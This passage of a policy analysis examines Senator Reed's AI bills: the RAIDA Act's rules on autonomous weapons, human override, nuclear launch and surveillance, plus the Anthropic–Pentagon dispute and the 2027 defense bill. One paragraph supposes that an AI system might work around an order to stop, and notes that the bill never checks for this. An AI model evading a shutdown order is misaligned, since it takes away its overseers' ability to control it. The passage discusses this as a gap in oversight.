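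S. 5616 is stronger than the FRONTIER Act on help with weapons. The FRONTIER Act counts such help as a catastrophic risk only if it is "not publicly available", and it excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. A developer could therefore argue that the act exempts a model's help in finding and understanding public knowledge, which was the main worry of the April letter. The baseline test in S. 5616 would have counted that help. Obernolte's bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the bill to smaller models as training became more efficient.

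On August 3, 2026, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly sent the administration the letter that described the OpenAI incident. They complained that the administration was restricting models through an "opaque" process and asked what standards, legal powers and appeals applied. They argued that evaluating frontier models properly "requires a statutory framework". S. 5616 would have answered several of their questions, because it named the responsible official, limited the grounds for a prohibition and guaranteed an explanation and an appeal. Reed did not sign the letter, although Coons is his partner on the RAIDA Act, their 2026 bill on military AI. Only five senators signed, so his absence is weak evidence of his views.

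The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed with Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The reviews would be internal and external (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

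The accord may produce useful audits, and unlike the review office proposed in S. 5616, it exists. But a company that broke a voluntary promise would not face the fines or prison terms that Reed and his cosponsors proposed. Reed appears to have made no public comment on the accord, and his view of the FRONTIER Act is unclear.

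## Reed on military AI: the Anthropic dispute and the 2026 defense bill

After S. 5616 expired, Reed's work on AI turned to defense. In May 2025 he joined other Senate Democrats in a statement against the Trump administration's AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The deals would send large numbers of advanced American chips to the Gulf, and the senators feared that adversaries such as China could get access to them. The 2024 framework had asked chip sellers to vet foreign customers for much the same reason. Reed's own bill came out of a dispute about the American military.

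### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic supplied its AI models to the Defense Department but barred it from using them to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or run fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and gave the company until February 27, 2026, to agree.

On the day of the deadline, Reed, Coons and two Republicans, Roger Wicker and Mitch McConnell, signed a private letter urging a settlement. Wicker and Reed lead the committee that writes defense policy, and McConnell and Coons lead the subcommittee that funds it. The letter doesn't show which side Reed favored, since either side could have settled by giving way.

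The Pentagon and Anthropic did not settle. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems, and Anthropic went to court. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* reports that the dispute prompted Coons and Reed to write the RAIDA Act, which they introduced on June 8, 2026.

The two sponsors presented the bill differently. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), Coons attacks the Pentagon for threatening companies that "balk at demands to perform illegal acts". Reed doesn't mention the dispute. He says the military needs every technical advantage and calls for international norms to regulate areas "where full human control over the technology is essential".

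Reed asked for more than his bill contains. The bill binds only the Defense Department, does not direct anyone to negotiate with other countries, and does not require "full human control" of a weapon. Coons complained about the punishment of AI companies, but the bill would not stop the Pentagon from designating another one a supply chain risk. It responds to the dispute by writing limits on military AI into law, and those limits would apply regardless of what a supplier's contract allowed.

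### What the RAIDA Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* begins by directing the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, under "continuous and rigorous human oversight". It covers AI software and autonomous weapon systems, defining the latter as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it.

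Operators must monitor these weapons and must be able to detect unintended behavior and shut down a system that misbehaves. Under the bill, an operator could watch a drone choose and strike one target after another without approving any of them, provided the operator could stop it. This is a weaker requirement than "humans in the loop", the phrase Axios uses to describe it, which usually means that a person approves each attack.

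Unlike the 2024 framework, the RAIDA Act addresses loss of control directly, though only within the military. Its testing rules call for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". But the override is only useful if the system obeys it. Reviewers would check protections against tampering and hacking, but the bill doesn't expressly require them to check whether an AI system might work around an order to stop. That omission hardly matters for a missile with simple image-recognition software, but it matters more for a frontier model that plans its own actions.

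The department would sort every system into one of two levels. A weapon would be Level 1 if its failure posed little or no risk to human life, and Level 2 if the risk were moderate or high. AI software would be Level 2 if it used legally protected personal or health data, or if its failure would severely harm the mission.

The sponsors' one-page summary, Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), describes this as scaling human oversight to the level of risk, but the bill's text barely does so. It defines its two "levels of human judgment" by risk and never specifies how much judgment either one requires. Both levels require the same reviews. The only added duty is a privacy assessment for Level 2 software, so putting a weapon in Level 2 adds no requirements.

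The reviews are more demanding. Suppose the Navy wants an armed drone boat that hunts enemy ships. Before it builds a prototype, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering must verify that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. The boat must be designed to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, or to stop or ask for new instructions if it can't. The under secretary also checks that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target and limits the chance and consequences of failure, and that there are plans for realistic testing. Lawyers also complete a preliminary review.

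Before the Navy puts the boat into service, the under secretary reviews it again, this time consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Navy must show that its crews can use the boat lawfully and with appropriate care. It also needs a way to notice when changes in the boat's surroundings or data might cause a failure. The department's Director for Operational Test and Evaluation must ensure that the boat works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

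This second verification lasts three years and also covers any "substantially similar variant". The bill doesn't define that phrase, which is a problem because AI developers now replace their best models within months. If the Navy kept the hull and weapons but installed a new model to choose targets, it could argue that the boat was a substantially similar variant and needed no new review. The testing rules would still require appropriate tests after such a change.

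The under secretary may also waive the updated legal review during a conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The text allows a temporary waiver "for longer than one year" and sets no maximum. This may be a drafting error for "no longer than one year".

Unlike S. 5616, the bill sets no penalties. It relies on the department to police itself and report to Congress every year until 2037. The department, which fought Anthropic over these limits, would therefore be the first to interpret them.

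### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The bill's central phrase comes from Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

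The directive and the bill both permit weapons that attack without a person's approval, so human judgment cannot mean approving every attack. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where to send a weapon, what it may attack and for how long. Those limits could be quite strict for a weapon that spends ten minutes looking for warships over an empty stretch of sea, but they would mean much less for one that spends a week over a city.

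One reason to leave the phrase flexible is that a ship defending itself against dozens of missiles may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to approve each shot. A rule that suited this case would be too loose for a drone hunting individual people. But Congress could have written separate rules for the two situations, and the bill's two levels were an obvious place to put them.

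Making the directive law would still stop defense secretaries from rewriting it without Congress, which they can now do at any time. But if the law doesn't define the standard, a secretary who wanted looser rules could keep the wording and change how the department interprets it.

The bill also copies most of the directive's exceptions. The bill's reviews and override rule would not apply to mines, unarmed vehicles, weapons that defend against sudden attacks, or autonomous cyber tools that the department reasonably judges to be non-lethal. In 2024 Reed treated cyber attacks as one of four extreme risks. An attack program that spreads beyond its target is a fairly likely way for the military to lose control of an AI system, but the RAIDA Act would not require an off switch for such a program if officials expected it to kill nobody.

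### When the override duty would lapse

According to the sponsors' summary, the military would need a manual override only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold comparable to manned systems". The bill contains no such threshold and no end date for the requirement. Instead, it lets the defense secretary exempt individual weapons from continuous human monitoring.

The secretary must first put the weapon through the ordinary review and then find it "safer and more reliable" for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. This is stricter than the summary suggests, since a weapon that only matched the alternatives would not qualify. The secretary must then notify the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of the House and Senate. If any of the four committees objects within 30 days, the exemption fails.

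The comparison is sensible in principle, because a tired or overloaded supervisor may not prevent many accidents, but it would be hard to carry out. Suppose a supervised drone attacks the wrong target in 2 percent of engagements and an unsupervised one does so in 1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, testers would need about 2,300 trials of each. They could run many of these in simulation, but an enemy trying to fool the weapon may behave in ways the simulation leaves out. The bill doesn't specify how much evidence the secretary needs.

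The committees' right to object may also be weaker than it looks. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a law, and an objection by one committee is not a law. Presidents have often honored such arrangements anyway, because the same committees control the department's budget.

The more serious flaw is that an exempt weapon no longer has to meet the bill's general policy, safety duties or review requirements. The testing rules would also lapse, because they apply only to systems covered by the general policy. A weapon operating without supervision would therefore not need the new verification that a supervised weapon needs every three years. The drafters probably did not intend this, and it would be easy to fix by exempting such weapons only from the duty of continuous monitoring.

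The ban on using lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply, because the exceptions don't extend to the bill's prohibitions. How much the ban would restrain an unsupervised weapon depends on how the department interprets "appropriate human judgment."

### Nuclear weapons and surveillance

The other two prohibitions concern nuclear launch and domestic surveillance. The bill forbids the secretary from using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon". An AI system could still analyze warnings of an incoming attack, select targets and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision. A president with a few minutes to decide might depend heavily on that analysis.

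Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of June 2, 2026 would have gone further by banning AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that the Armed Services Committee's later text, largely based on the Coons-Reed bill, contains no such ban. One argument for leaving it out is that a broad ban could also cover software that plans routes or estimates damage to nearby towns, which might make a strike plan less destructive. But the sponsors could have restricted only the riskier uses, such as letting a model choose targets during a crisis.

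The surveillance clause bars the department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used". That wording seems meant to cover data the government buys. If the department bought phone location records from a data broker and used a model to trace the movements of people who attended a protest, the ban would appear to apply.

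The clause then makes an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If the purchase and analysis were otherwise legal, the department could argue that the exception covers them. On that reading, the clause bans little that was not already illegal. Courts try not to interpret a law so that it does nothing, so they might limit the exception to programs that Congress has expressly authorized, though the sponsors could have written that limit into the clause.

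This also weakens the bill as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The Pentagon had asked to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and the exception comes close to granting that for surveillance. Anthropic's other limit was on fully autonomous weapons, which the bill permits with an unspecified level of human judgment. The Arms Control Association says the committee's version has less specific protections against domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals. Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly had introduced their own bills.

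### The case for fewer restrictions

The Pentagon had a reasonable argument in its dispute with Anthropic. Elected officials and the laws they pass should determine how the armed forces fight, and a contractor that can forbid lawful uses of its product has a kind of veto over military operations. A commander would not want to learn during a war that a supplier's terms ruled out a mission.

A second argument is that an override requires a connection between the weapon and its operator, which enemies try to jam. A drone that must stop whenever it loses contact is easy to defeat. If China or Russia fielded weapons that kept fighting without a connection, American forces that always needed a supervisor could be at a serious disadvantage.

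Coons and Reed accept much of this. They warn in their summary that falling behind China and Russia in military AI risks "ceding decisive military advantage", and their bill would require the department to use as much AI as practicable. They reply that human oversight "is not a brake on adoption" but makes lasting adoption possible. They offer no evidence for this in the summary, although the reasoning is plausible. Commanders are unlikely to rely on weapons they don't trust, and one accident that killed American troops or many civilians could set back a whole program.

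The Anthropic dispute offers some support for the sponsors' view. The Pentagon and one of its main AI suppliers fell out partly because no law settled what the military could do with the technology, and the dispute went to court. Clear statutory limits might have prevented it. They would also address the Pentagon's complaint about contractors, because Congress would set the rules. The sponsors' argument is weaker where their bill is vague, since a ban with such a broad exception would do little to reassure a company worried about surveillance.

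### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the NDAA on June 10, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely followed their bill, along with substantial parts of a bill by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. This was a success for Reed, because Congress passes the NDAA every year and his 2024 proposals never got a committee vote.

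The committee also improved on the original in several ways, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee's text spells out what human judgment requires of a system, including supervision by operators, a way to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets, which investigators would need to find out why a weapon had struck the wrong building. The text would also create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and extend the nuclear ban to the decision to detonate a weapon.

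The testing may be difficult to carry out because the committee gave much of the work to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds in the same year. Congress could reject the cut, but requiring rigorous tests by law will achieve little if the office lacks the staff to run them.

The Arms Control Association concluded that the committee emphasized human responsibility while "largely endorsing" the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. That is fair, and the endorsement probably helps explain why Republicans agreed. Reed got rules for how the military reviews and supervises these weapons, but he did not try to stop it from building them.

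The defense bill then stalled over other issues. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take it up, short of the three-fifths it needed, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). Democrats objected to the war in Iran and the size of the defense budget. Jewish Insider's *Amid Iran war concerns, Democrats pump brakes on Senate defense bill* (2026) quotes Reed as saying he still supported provisions in the bill "but I cannot vote to proceed". He was willing to delay his own AI rules over the war and the budget. Breaking Defense's *Senate Democrats block NDAA amid concerns on Iran War, budget topline* (2026) reports that he said lawmakers could revive the bill quickly if "stars align", and that settling the budget would be the most practical step.

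The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, as Williams reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). An earlier draft from a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, similar to the Senate committee's repository, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. If the House kept both proposals, incident reporting would be one of the easier points for negotiators to agree on, while the limits on surveillance and lethal force might be harder.

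In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's version. By early December, negotiators were close to a final text. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that they could release it within days. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chip exports, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China. On December 5, it was still unclear whether the final text would keep the committee's rules on autonomous weapons. If negotiators drop them, Reed could try again in the fiscal 2028 bill, which he expects to write as chairman.
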